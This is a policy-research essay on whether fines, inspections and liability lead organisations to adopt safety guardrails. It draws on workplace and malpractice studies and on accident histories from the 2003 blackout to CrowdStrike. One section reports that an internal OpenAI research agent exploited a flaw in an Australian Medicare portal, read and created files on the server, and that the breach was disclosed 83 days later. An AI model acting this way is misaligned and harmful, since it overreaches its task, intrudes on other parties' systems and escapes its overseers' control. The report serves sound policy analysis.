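Factories and hospitals have faced inspections, fines and lawsuits for decades. In several cases, chance or a change in the law put more pressure on some of them than on others, and economists have used the difference to estimate how penalties affect injuries. No study from 2025 or 2026 could measure whether the EU AI Act's fines for missing guardrails make hospitals or banks safer, because the duties they enforce have not yet taken effect. Lawsuits over AI already cost some companies money, but the cases are too few, and too many end in private settlements, to compare deployers statistically.

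### Inspections and publicity

Inspectors often visit a workplace because of a complaint or an accident, so the workplaces they inspect tend to be more dangerous than others already. California regulators also inspected some randomly chosen workplaces in high-injury industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for a random inspection but did not get one.

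Injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The 95% confidence intervals, converted from logarithms, are about 2% to 16% for injury rates and 8% to 40% for costs, so the effect was probably real but its size is uncertain. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close.

The main weakness is the comparison group. The US Department of Labor, in an appraisal with the same title, explains that the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew its random sample, so they had to pick similar firms afterwards. Inspectors may have been supposed to visit some of these firms but skipped them. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which is reassuring, but the Department rates the evidence as moderate because the researchers did not form the groups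 at random.

The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which can also fall when employers discourage claims. But that would mostly remove small claims and so raise the average cost of the rest. The average cost instead fell by about 18% on the central estimates, which suggests that the workplaces did become safer. The reason is less clear, because an inspector can both impose a fine and point out a hazard that the manager has overlooked, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

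Publicity about a fine can affect firms that no inspector has visited. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, told its regional offices to issue a press release for any fine of at least $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but in most regions only the first gets a press release. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers had no reason to bargain a fine down to just below it. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff to estimate how the publicity affected other workplaces.

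After a press release about one workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within about three miles, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). The effect was weaker further away, but Johnson (2022) calculated that workplaces within 50 kilometres improved three-quarters as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected each of them.

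Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. This number is much less certain than the basic result because it depends on other research into how much an inspection achieves. In a 2017 draft, Johnson gave a deliberately cautious figure of at least 40.

Besides fewer violations, Johnson found fewer inspections triggered by a death or another very serious accident. Better paperwork alone could reduce violations, but a firm could not easily use it to reduce these inspections.

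Both effects are surprisingly large given how little most employers had to fear from the fines themselves. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections across the 8 million workplaces they were responsible for. The average workplace therefore had less than a 1% chance of an inspection that year, and one that would have owed $40,000 if inspected had an expected fine of under $400. Becker's calculation implies that hardly any firm would spend much to avoid that.

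Johnson's explanation is that employers feared their workers would use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Workplaces improved substantially in areas where unions were strong and not at all where they were weak. Areas with strong unions also differ from others in many ways, including their politics and industries, so this explanation is less certain than the main finding. If it is right, publicity improves safety only when someone has the power to act on it.

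Fines seem to make inspections more effective. Johnson's draft cites research on pollution control by Shimshack and Ward, who found that inspections ending in a fine substantially reduced violations across the state, while inspections ending without one had no detectable effect on other firms.

In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate offences more broadly. Neither changes in the law nor punishments had a significant deterrent effect on companies by themselves. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, did deter them, but not consistently across types of study. Only combinations of measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The researchers recommend regular inspections together with some education or cooperation with the industry. However, "corporate crime" covers very different kinds of behaviour,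 and the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, a research funder, gives the review a confidence rating of "low" in its evidence database.

### Liability for medical errors

Researchers can test whether liability prevents injuries by checking whether injuries increase when a government reduces it. Many American states have capped the damages patients can receive for pain, suffering and other losses without a market price. If the threat of damages makes hospitals careful, injuries should rise after a state adopts a cap.

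Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that their measures of non-fatal harm to hospital patients rose after states capped malpractice damages. Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed an earlier version for the law journal Jotwell. By her account, it compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 that had no caps. Preventable injuries in hospital rose gradually in the five states, by 10–15%, but deaths did not rise noticeably.

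Relias Media reports that the increase in injuries included bloodstream infections from catheters, which seldom lead to lawsuits, as well as objects that surgeons had left inside patients, which are much more likely to. This could mean that hospitals cut back on safety generally, for example by spending less on it, and not only on preventing the errors that patients sue over.

The study's injury counts came from billing records, which miss many errors. A bigger problem is that the evidence comes from only five states, which all changed their laws within about two years. Zabinski and Black acknowledge that some other change in those states' hospitals could have caused the increase.

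Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied a more extreme case: active-duty members of the US armed forces, who cannot sue over negligent treatment by military doctors on base. Their families can sue, and so can service members treated at civilian hospitals. They used records covering nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, and also looked at what happened when base hospitals closed and patients had to go elsewhere. Patients who could not sue were no more likely to die or to return to hospital unexpectedly, though Frakes and Gruber describe their evidence as "suggestive".

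NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the research, gives two reasons for caution. Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be salaried, and service members are healthier than most patients. Harm is probably harder to detect in healthy patients, since few of them die regardless of the care they receive.

These results conflict less than they seem to. On a military base, soldiers who cannot sue and spouses who can are treated in the same hospital. If the hospital trains its staff well or controls infections carefully because some patients can sue, the soldiers benefit too. Comparing the two groups shows how liability affects doctors' decisions about individual patients, but it largely misses the effect on precautions that protect everyone. State caps reduce liability for the whole hospital, so Zabinski and Black had a better chance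 of detecting a change in those precautions. A dose limit in a hospital's ordering software also protects every patient, so their study is the more relevant of the two to AI guardrails, although its design is weaker.

Most other research has not found that caps harm patients. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reform and concluded that caps generally do not lead to worse outcomes. Zabinski and Black's study is an exception, as is one that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications. Two other studies found fewer accidental deaths after caps. A hospital association, whose members benefit from caps, funded the review. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a study may find no effect only because its estimates are too imprecise to detect one.

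The legal standard of care may matter more than the size of the award. In a 2016 study from the review, Frakes and Jena found that higher malpractice standards reduced injuries to mothers and preventable complications in areas where care had been poor, with no detectable change where care was already good. Both results fit the economic analysis of negligence.

How the law divides damages between defendants may also affect safety. Under joint and several liability, a patient can collect the whole award from any one defendant, even one only slightly at fault. Many states have limited this rule. In obstetrics, Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results in which care improved after such limits, three that showed no change and none in which it got worse. This may be because doctors take more care when they cannot leave a richer defendant to pay for their mistakes. A hospital and an AI provider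 that share the blame for an overdose might respond the same way, but nobody has tested this.

### How strong the evidence for liability is overall

*Does Tort Deter?* (Van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) combines earlier reviews of the evidence on several kinds of liability. Most of the studies tested whether harm increased after a government or an insurance policy reduced liability.

| Who or what is liable | Findings when liability was lower or differed |
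|---|---|
| Doctors and hospitals | Most studies found no decline in the quality of care |
| Drivers | Six studies found 2–15% more fatal accidents, and five found no effect |
| Company directors, to shareholders | Directors with liability insurance took more risks, such as overpaying for other firms |
| Makers of defective products | Mixed results from two studies |
| Polluters | Nothing conclusive from four studies |
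| Employers, for workplace injuries | Contradictory results from five studies |

Only the evidence on company directors clearly supports deterrence. Van Rooij and Brownlee conclude that nobody knows whether liability deters the other kinds of harm. The evidence on products, pollution and workplaces comes from a review published in 1992, and some of it is historical description with no statistical test. Product liability is probably the closest match to the liability of an AI provider, but the evidence on it consists of two studies with mixed results from more than thirty years ago, which is a very weak basis for predicting how providers will respond.

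Liability may also have little effect because so few victims use it. Van Rooij and Brownlee cite figures showing that only 2–3% of patients injured by medical negligence file a claim, and about half of those claimants receive any money, so perhaps 1–1.5% of injured patients are paid. In the earlier example, the guardrail was worth buying only if the company expected to pay for at least two-thirds of the harm. Doctors are also usually insured, and Engstrom notes that careless doctors seldom pay higher premiums than careful ones.

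Laboratory evidence supports this explanation. Eisenberg and Engel had students play a game in which players could claim damages from anyone who harmed the group. Damages equal to the harm did not stop cooperation from breaking down. Players behaved better only if claims were likely to succeed or damages were tripled. The players were students rather than hospital managers, but the result matches what the economic models predict when many victims go unpaid.

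Research on crime suggests that punishment deters people only when it is fairly likely. Van Rooij and Brownlee cite thresholds of 25–40%, depending on the offence. The OSHA results do not fit this, because employers responded to publicity even though fewer than one workplace in a hundred was inspected each year. One reason may be that people seldom know the true odds. A local newspaper story about a nearby competitor could make an inspection seem much more likely than it is.

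### Defensive practice, paperwork and market exit

Penalties can also lead organisations to protect themselves without protecting anyone else. Frakes and Gruber found that patients who could not sue received about 5% less care overall and 22% less diagnostic testing than those who could. The possibility of a lawsuit seems to have increased testing with no measurable benefit to patients. Tests are useful to a doctor who expects to be sued because they leave a record that the doctor was careful.

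Some studies found that doctors ordered fewer X-rays and scans after caps on malpractice damages, while one found that spending on imaging rose. Courtemanche and Garuccio are more confident that caps reduce other kinds of treatment and attract doctors to a state. Liability can therefore hurt patients by making it harder to find a doctor, especially in specialties where lawsuits are common.

People who fear liability do not necessarily know what the law requires. Van Rooij and Brownlee describe a study in which doctors in Texas were much more afraid of lawsuits than doctors in Denmark and practised more defensive medicine, yet knew less about the law. A hospital that is vaguely afraid of being sued over AI might similarly make a nurse approve every order, mainly to collect the signatures.

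Inspections can also produce paperwork, as North Carolina's opioid law did, so the best way to tell whether they improve safety is to measure injuries as well as compliance. The studies of workplace inspections and press releases measured both and found real improvements. However, most of the hazards in those workplaces were physical, so an inspector could check directly whether a machine had a cover instead of relying on a form.

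A supplier can also respond to liability by leaving the market. *Punishing Robots* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes what happened to medical implants after problems emerged with jaw implants made by Vitek. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved the jaw implants, and surgeons considered them safe. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990 facing many lawsuits, and patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material and had far more money.

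DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, while its revenue from the material had been only a few thousand dollars. Many other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants, including implants for parts of the body other than the jaw.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, leaving out the technologies involved in the lawsuits. The two groups grew in parallel before 1990, but over the next five years implant patents fell substantially compared with the others, apparently because device makers expected shortages of materials. In 1998 Congress passed a law that protects suppliers from such lawsuits if they take no part in designing, making, testing or distributing the implant. The study counted only patents, so it cannot show how many patients went without an implant.

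Providers of general-purpose AI models are in some ways like DuPont. They supply one component of a hospital's ordering agent, may earn little from that hospital, and have more money than almost anyone else a patient could sue. A provider that cannot control how a hospital uses its model might refuse to sell to hospitals. The risk is probably greatest for small suppliers of specialised software, including guardrail makers.

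Liability can also encourage suppliers to develop safer products. Galasso and Luo found that medical device patents fell by an average of 15% after states capped malpractice damages, with the largest fall in fields where doctors were most likely to be sued. They argue that doctors who fear lawsuits buy monitors and other devices that reduce the risk of an error, so protecting doctors from lawsuits reduces demand for these devices. The number of highest-quality patents did not fall, so the loss to patients may have been smaller than the overall fall in patents.

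Viscusi and Moore found a similar pattern in the research spending of large American manufacturers in the early 1980s. Firms with higher liability costs spent more on research when those costs were low or moderate, but the relationship reversed when they were very high. This is a correlation over five years, and firms with risky products may do more research for other reasons. But together with the device patents, it suggests that making hospitals moderately liable for AI errors could create a market for guardrails, while extreme liability for suppliers could shrink it.

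### Dean Ball's doubts about liability

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argues that liability alone "only weakly incentivizes" companies to reduce the risk of catastrophic accidents, because the costs are so extreme that managers tend to avoid thinking about them. Ball mentions empirical evidence for this but names no study.

Some evidence suggests that liability deters harm, although readers could easily take Ball to mean that it generally does not. Zabinski and Black found more injuries after damage caps, about half of the studies of drivers found more deaths when liability was removed, and insured directors took more risks. But most studies of hospitals found no such effect, and anyone who expects liability to make ordinary AI errors much rarer has to explain why.

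Ball's claim about catastrophes remains untested. Medical injuries, car crashes and bad acquisitions are common, and none of these studies measured what firms do about an accident that might happen once in fifty years. However, the economic models of judgment-proof firms give good reason to agree with Ball.

The implant lawsuits are the closest thing to a test of Ball's argument, and they only partly support it. Suppliers took the possibility of enormous legal costs so seriously that they abandoned a market, but they did so after watching Vitek collapse and DuPont go to court. They also withdrew instead of making implants safer. Managers may well disregard a catastrophe until a similar company suffers one, and then overreact. If the same happened with AI, companies would adopt too few guardrails before the first large cascade, and too many suppliers would leave the market after it.

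For catastrophic risks, Ball suggests technical standards or a collective insurance scheme instead of ordinary lawsuits. The workplace studies give some support to standards, provided someone checks whether firms meet them.

### How far these results apply to AI

The evidence is strongest for inspections, but AI systems would be harder to inspect than physical workplaces. In 2009 OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 for violations that included a lack of "standard guardrails". An inspector can see that a physical rail is missing. To find out whether a hospital's AI agent can exceed a maximum dose, an inspector would have to enter dangerous test orders and check whether the software blocked them. If inspectors only read the hospital's documents, the 9.4% fall in injuries after workplace inspections would not indicate how much they would improve safety.

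Publicity could work well for AI because many deployers use the same products. The employers Johnson studied reacted to news about a nearby workplace in their own industry. If two hundred hospitals used the same ordering agent, a fine at one would give the others an even better reason to react, wherever it was. Someone would still need to pressure them, and patients in a town with one hospital have little power to do so. Doctors and nurses might have more power if they refused to work with an agent that had been in the news.

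Liability is likely to be a weaker deterrent for AI errors than for ordinary medical errors. A worker who loses a finger knows which employer to claim from. Patients injured by a doctor usually know who treated them, yet very few of those injured by negligence file a claim. Victims of an AI error or a cascading failure will often find the cause harder to trace. Better logs and the EU's new disclosure rules help only those who suspect that something went wrong.

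Nearly all of the hospital research also measured the effects of lowering liability, whereas AI providers in Europe are about to face more of it. Raising liability may not have an equal and opposite effect. Hospitals that already have safety staff and good habits may keep them for years after liability is capped, but an AI provider with neither has to build both.

Another problem is that a penalty could reduce rare accidents without anyone being able to tell. Suppose that inspections cut a company's yearly chance of a serious AI accident by a tenth, from 2% to 1.8%. Researchers would need about 73,000 company-years of data with inspections, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting this reduction by the usual statistical standard. Levine and colleagues had 5,593 company-years in total. Correlated failures would make detection even harder, because an error that affects 200 hospitals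 on the same day is closer to one independent event than to 200.

Regulators will therefore probably have to judge AI penalties by something more frequent than disasters, such as the share of dangerous test orders that hospitals' systems block. Johnson's research is a useful model because it counted violations, which are common, and then checked whether serious accidents also fell. Checking whether AI cascades have become rarer may take decades, and until then a regulator could not be sure that a system that blocks every dangerous test order would also stop a real failure.

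## Accidents that led regulators to require guardrails

Serious accidents are too rare for most statistical tests, but investigators reconstruct the largest ones almost minute by minute, and their reports can show how a regulator comes to require a guardrail. In five well-documented cases between 2003 and 2026, no fine led to a new rule, because either the fine came after the rule or nobody paid one. Several of the new rules built on a draft or a device that existed before the accident. Four of the cases involved ordinary automation, and one involved an AI agent.

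### The 2003 blackout and mandatory grid standards

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, an ordinary alarm program stalled in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the last valid alarm at 14:14. FirstEnergy had not set up a warning for the failure of the alarm system itself, so its operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

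When the server running the alarm program failed at 14:41, the system moved the program, still stalled, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The backup gave no protection because the fault moved with the program, much as a second copy of an AI model would repeat the first copy's mistake. Each failure triggered a page to the company's computer staff, who worked on the servers without telling the control room.

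Starting at 15:05, three high-voltage lines shut down after touching trees that FirstEnergy had failed to trim. Other grid companies phoned with warnings, but FirstEnergy's operators discounted them because their own outdated information showed no problem. The regional coordinator, MISO, could give little help because its main analysis tools had effectively been out of service since 12:15. As lines failed, their power shifted to the remaining lines and overloaded them. Another major line shut down just before 16:06, and within about six minutes the north-eastern grid had broken into separate islands.

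The simplest missing guardrail was a warning that the alarm system had failed. A stronger one would have been to deliberately cut off some customers around Cleveland to relieve the overloaded lines, but FirstEnergy never did so. An inspector might have missed the danger, because at 15:05, just before the first of the three lines failed, the grid was electrically within its limits and could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible faults. By then the operators had been without alarms for about 50 minutes.

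The 2003 Northeast blackout affected about 50 million people and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Investigators found seven violations of the reliability rules by FirstEnergy and the regional coordinators, but nobody paid a fine. The rules came from NERC, an industry council that had no power to impose penalties or to make a company fix problems found in an audit.

Congress made reliability rules mandatory in August 2005 and put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in charge of approving them. In March 2007, FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* approved 83 of 107 proposed standards. According to Troutman's *The Brief History of Mandatory Reliability Standards*, they became enforceable on 18 June 2007, almost four years after the 2003 blackout. One covered tree trimming near major lines, which NERC's earlier rules had left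 undefined. A requirement for an alarm that alerts operators when the alarm system fails took effect only in 2018.

The idea of mandatory rules predates the blackout. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) traces it to the 1990s, when competition between power companies was weakening the peer pressure that had kept them following the voluntary rules. A NERC panel called for enforceable standards in 1997, and the industry agreed on draft legislation in February 1999. Congress passed none of the several bills that contained the draft. First and Faugust, both lawyers at FERC, conclude that the blackout created the political momentum to pass the law, which used the industry's draft almost word for word.

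Regulators began issuing fines once the rules were in force. In 2009, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout that cut off almost a million customers. Regulators had fined no one for the 2003 blackout, which was many times larger but happened before the rules took effect.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010, ordinary automation caused a failure in the American stock market. A large investor used an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The joint report of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that the program was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period,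 these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

The fall spread from futures to shares as buyers withdrew from both markets. The main indices lost 5–6% within minutes, and a few shares sold for a cent while others sold for $100,000. A circuit breaker on the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and futures prices began to recover as soon as trading resumed. Individual shares had no such guardrail, and the market-wide circuit breakers introduced after the 1987 crash did not trip because the indices never fell far enough.

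Most prices recovered within half an hour, so the regulators did not give a figure for total losses. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The investor who started the selling paid no penalty. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, agreed to pay $38.6 million for manipulating the futures market over several years, including on the day of the crash. Economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

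Five weeks after the crash, before anyone had fully explained it, the SEC approved a five-minute trading pause for any share in the S&P 500 index whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. Regulators could act so fast partly because they were extending a familiar device. From 2013, the SEC replaced these pauses with a system that blocks trades outside a moving price band.

The SEC proposed its market access rule in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it in November. The rule requires brokers to automatically block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or appear to be mistakes. Brokers had to comply with most of it by July 2011, so it was already in force when Knight Capital, one of the largest brokers in the country, lost control of its trading software on 1 August 2012.

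According to the SEC's enforcement order, a technician copied new trading code to seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the last one. When the market opened, customers' orders activated an obsolete program on the eighth server, which kept buying and selling because it no longer registered when an order was complete. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made those servers run the old program too. In 45 minutes, the company made about four million trades in 154 stocks.

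Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected these positions, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. The account ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares bought and $3.15 billion sold short. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. The emails and FirstEnergy's pagers both fit the laboratory finding that detecting an error does little to contain it unless the detection can also trigger a stop.

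The mistake cost Knight more than $460 million. In October 2013 the SEC fined it $12 million, in the first case under the market access rule. No new rule for brokers followed. In 2014 the SEC adopted stricter technology requirements for exchanges and clearing houses, but these did not cover brokers like Knight. In 2023 it proposed extending them to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

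The economic models do not easily explain Knight's failure, because the firm bore nearly all of the loss itself. A control that cut the yearly chance of such a loss by one percentage point would have saved it $4.6 million a year on average, and connecting an existing limit would probably have cost far less. Most likely, its managers had never imagined this failure, in which case the threat of a larger fine would not have helped much.

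### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

MCAS, a flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX, was ordinary software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high for safe flight. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A faulty sensor reading activated MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

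The false reading also set off several other warnings, so the pilots had to identify a single fault from a confusing mixture of alarms. Each time they raised the nose, MCAS could lower it again. Before the first crash, most pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. The missing guardrails were a comparison between the sensors, which would have required no new sensor, and a limit on how often and how strongly MCAS could act.

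The crashes killed 346 people, and the groundings and compensation cost Boeing about $20 billion. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS. Only $243.6 million of that was a fine, while $1.77 billion compensated airlines and $500 million went to the victims' families. As with Cruise, prosecutors punished the company for what it had told a regulator, not for the missing guardrail.

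In November 2020, the FAA required technical guardrails on MCAS before the Boeing 737 MAX could fly again. MCAS now compares the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about such systems and gives the agency more control over the company employees who approve designs on its behalf.

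Both measures came before the criminal fine, so the fine could not have caused them. Losing permission to fly was a much stronger incentive. Boeing had started to redesign MCAS after the first crash, but airlines kept flying the old version until the second. The grounding then lasted 20 months in the United States, and Boeing could not end it until the FAA accepted the new design.

### The CrowdStrike outage

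CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small file describing new threats to look for. The company's analysis found that the file relied on 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, the computer crashed, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike uses AI to detect attacks, but an ordinary programming error caused these crashes.

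The crashes were a correlated failure. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft. Staff often had to repair them one at a time. In some organisations, the crashes then caused a cascade. Delta Air Lines' scheduling system fell behind, so the airline lost track of its crews and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

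A staged release, in which a few computers receive an update before the rest, would have prevented most of the damage. CrowdStrike sent threat files to every customer at once. It let customers delay only new versions of the main software, and many thought that option gave them this guardrail. A hospital or bank could therefore have followed a cautious update policy and still lost the use of its computers. Hospitals that let an AI provider update a model remotely could face the same problem.

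The insurance analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, with health care and banking losing the most. Delta put its loss at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped what Delta could recover in the "single-digit millions", less than 2% of that loss. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, which may allow it to recover more than the cap.

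A year after the outage, no regulator had fined CrowdStrike. Members of Congress questioned a CrowdStrike executive in September 2024, but Congress passed no law requiring staged releases. CrowdStrike voluntarily introduced them, added an extra check to its software, and gave customers more control. Microsoft began work on letting security products run outside the core of Windows. These guardrails are not fully enforceable, because CrowdStrike could drop staged releases without breaking any rule made in response to the outage.

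### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

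The portal had a flaw that let outsiders send commands to the server without a password. The agent used it to read program files and settings, list other files and create a small test file. OpenAI said it found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records or kept its access. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were potentially compromised. The known harm did not spread from the portal to other systems, so this was not a cascading failure.

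OpenAI had no hard limit to keep an agent without normal safeguards away from other organisations' servers, and no check that could catch the intrusion while it was happening. Its security team recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about it after nine days.

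Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI has paid no penalty. When reporters asked whether it had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model's harmful conduct. The offence would resemble negligence but would lead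 to a conviction instead of damages. The legislation is due in 2027, so none of these guardrails is enforceable yet.

The official review by the prime minister's department (PM&C), *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and found that the government's own procedures were not designed for such an incident. It recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. Ministers went further, and The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) describes mandatory reporting as a firm plan.

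Australia was already changing its AI policy before the breach, so the breach explains only part of the change. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* had set out an approach based on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute. Critics considered this too weak. In March, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) noted in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* that the government had dropped its own proposal for an expert advisory body.

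FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026) reported that in July Albanese promised an AI office in the prime minister's department and an end to the case-by-case approach. The agent had already entered the portal, but the government did not learn of it for another two months, so the breach cannot have led to that decision. It probably did lead to the later emphasis on prompt reporting. By 25 September, a day after the breach became front-page news, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) was describing mandatory reporting as a possible part of the 2027 laws.

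### Losses and penalties side by side

The flash crash and Knight's loss appear separately here because they had different causes and penalties.

| Accident | Loss | Fine or other penalty | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, 2003 | $4–10 billion in the US | None | Mandatory grid standards, enforceable after almost four years |
| Flash crash, 2010 | No official total | None for the seller; $38.6 million from a trader for manipulation | Pauses in individual shares, after five weeks |
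| Knight Capital, 2012 | Over $460 million | $12 million | None for brokers; the market access rule came first |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 deaths and about $20 billion for Boeing | $243.6 million criminal fine, plus compensation | Sensor comparison and a certification law, 20–21 months after the second crash |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies | None in the first year | None |
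| OpenAI and Medicare, 2026 | Minor, with no known access to patients' records | None so far | Planned for 2027 |

Even when authorities imposed fines, they were small. Knight's fine was 2.6% of its loss, and Boeing's criminal fine was a little over 1% of what the crashes cost the company. The accidents gave both companies a far stronger financial reason to improve safety than anything regulators did afterwards.

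FirstEnergy and CrowdStrike had less reason to spend money on guardrails because other people bore most of the losses. After the blackout, Congress gave regulators the power to supply the missing incentive, but CrowdStrike's customers had only their contracts and the courts after its outage.

### Whether the accident, the fine or the politics produced the rule

Given the order of events, fines probably did not produce any of these rules. Nobody could fine FirstEnergy, and the SEC approved its trading pauses years before anyone was charged over the flash crash. The SEC fined Knight under a rule that already existed. Fines seem to matter later, by giving companies a reason to obey existing rules.

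The size of an accident also does little to explain whether new rules follow. The CrowdStrike outage cost billions and led to no new law, while an intrusion with minor direct effects contributed to Australia's plans for a regulator. The difference may be who was affected. The agent had entered a government system, and the government learned of it late from a foreign company. CrowdStrike admitted its mistake within hours, and its victims were mostly businesses that had signed contracts and could sue.

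Having a proposal ready seems to have helped in several cases. Congress had the industry's draft for the grid, and the SEC had more than twenty years of experience with circuit breakers. In Australia, the political change had begun before the government knew of the breach. The Boeing case fits this pattern less well, because the MCAS requirements came from the redesign and much of the certification law came from investigations after the crashes. That may be one reason they took longer than the trading pauses, although redesigning an aircraft would have taken longer anyway.

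A rule that follows an accident does not always address the guardrail that failed. The 2007 grid standards did not require FirstEnergy's missing alarm, and the 2020 aviation law mostly concerns disclosure and oversight. In Australia, a reporting deadline would have given the government an earlier warning but would not have kept the agent out of the portal. The planned safety duties might keep agents out, depending on what the legislation says. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government also told departments to review the security of outdated computer systems.

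### Serious failures that led to no rule

Earlier blackouts show that a disaster can reveal a problem without leading to an enforceable rule. In November 1965 a blackout cut off about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. In response, the industry set up the council that became NERC, but the council relied entirely on peer pressure and the companies' self-interest. New York lost power again in 1977, and large parts of the western grid failed in 1996. According to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004), the task force found the causes of the 2003 blackout "strikingly similar" to those of earlier ones. Congress therefore had good evidence of the danger for decades before it acted.

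The pattern recurred in Texas after the grid rules became mandatory. In February 2011, freezing weather disabled power plants, and millions of people lost electricity. Federal investigators recommended protecting the plants against cold, but neither the state nor federal regulators required this of every plant. In February 2021, a longer freeze left more than 4.5 million people without power, and federal investigators counted at least 210 deaths. Four months later, Texas passed a law requiring protection against cold. The two failures show how long a known weakness can last without an enforceable rule, though neither began with software.

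Near misses are even easier to ignore. The aircraft in the Lion Air crash had the same sensor fault on its previous flight, the evening before. The crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. Their report left out some of what had happened. Mechanics returned the aircraft to service, and it crashed the next morning with a different crew.

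After the first crash, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots of an existing emergency procedure but did not at first require a new guardrail. A congressional investigation later revealed that in December 2018 the agency had estimated that the MAX might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

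### What case histories can establish

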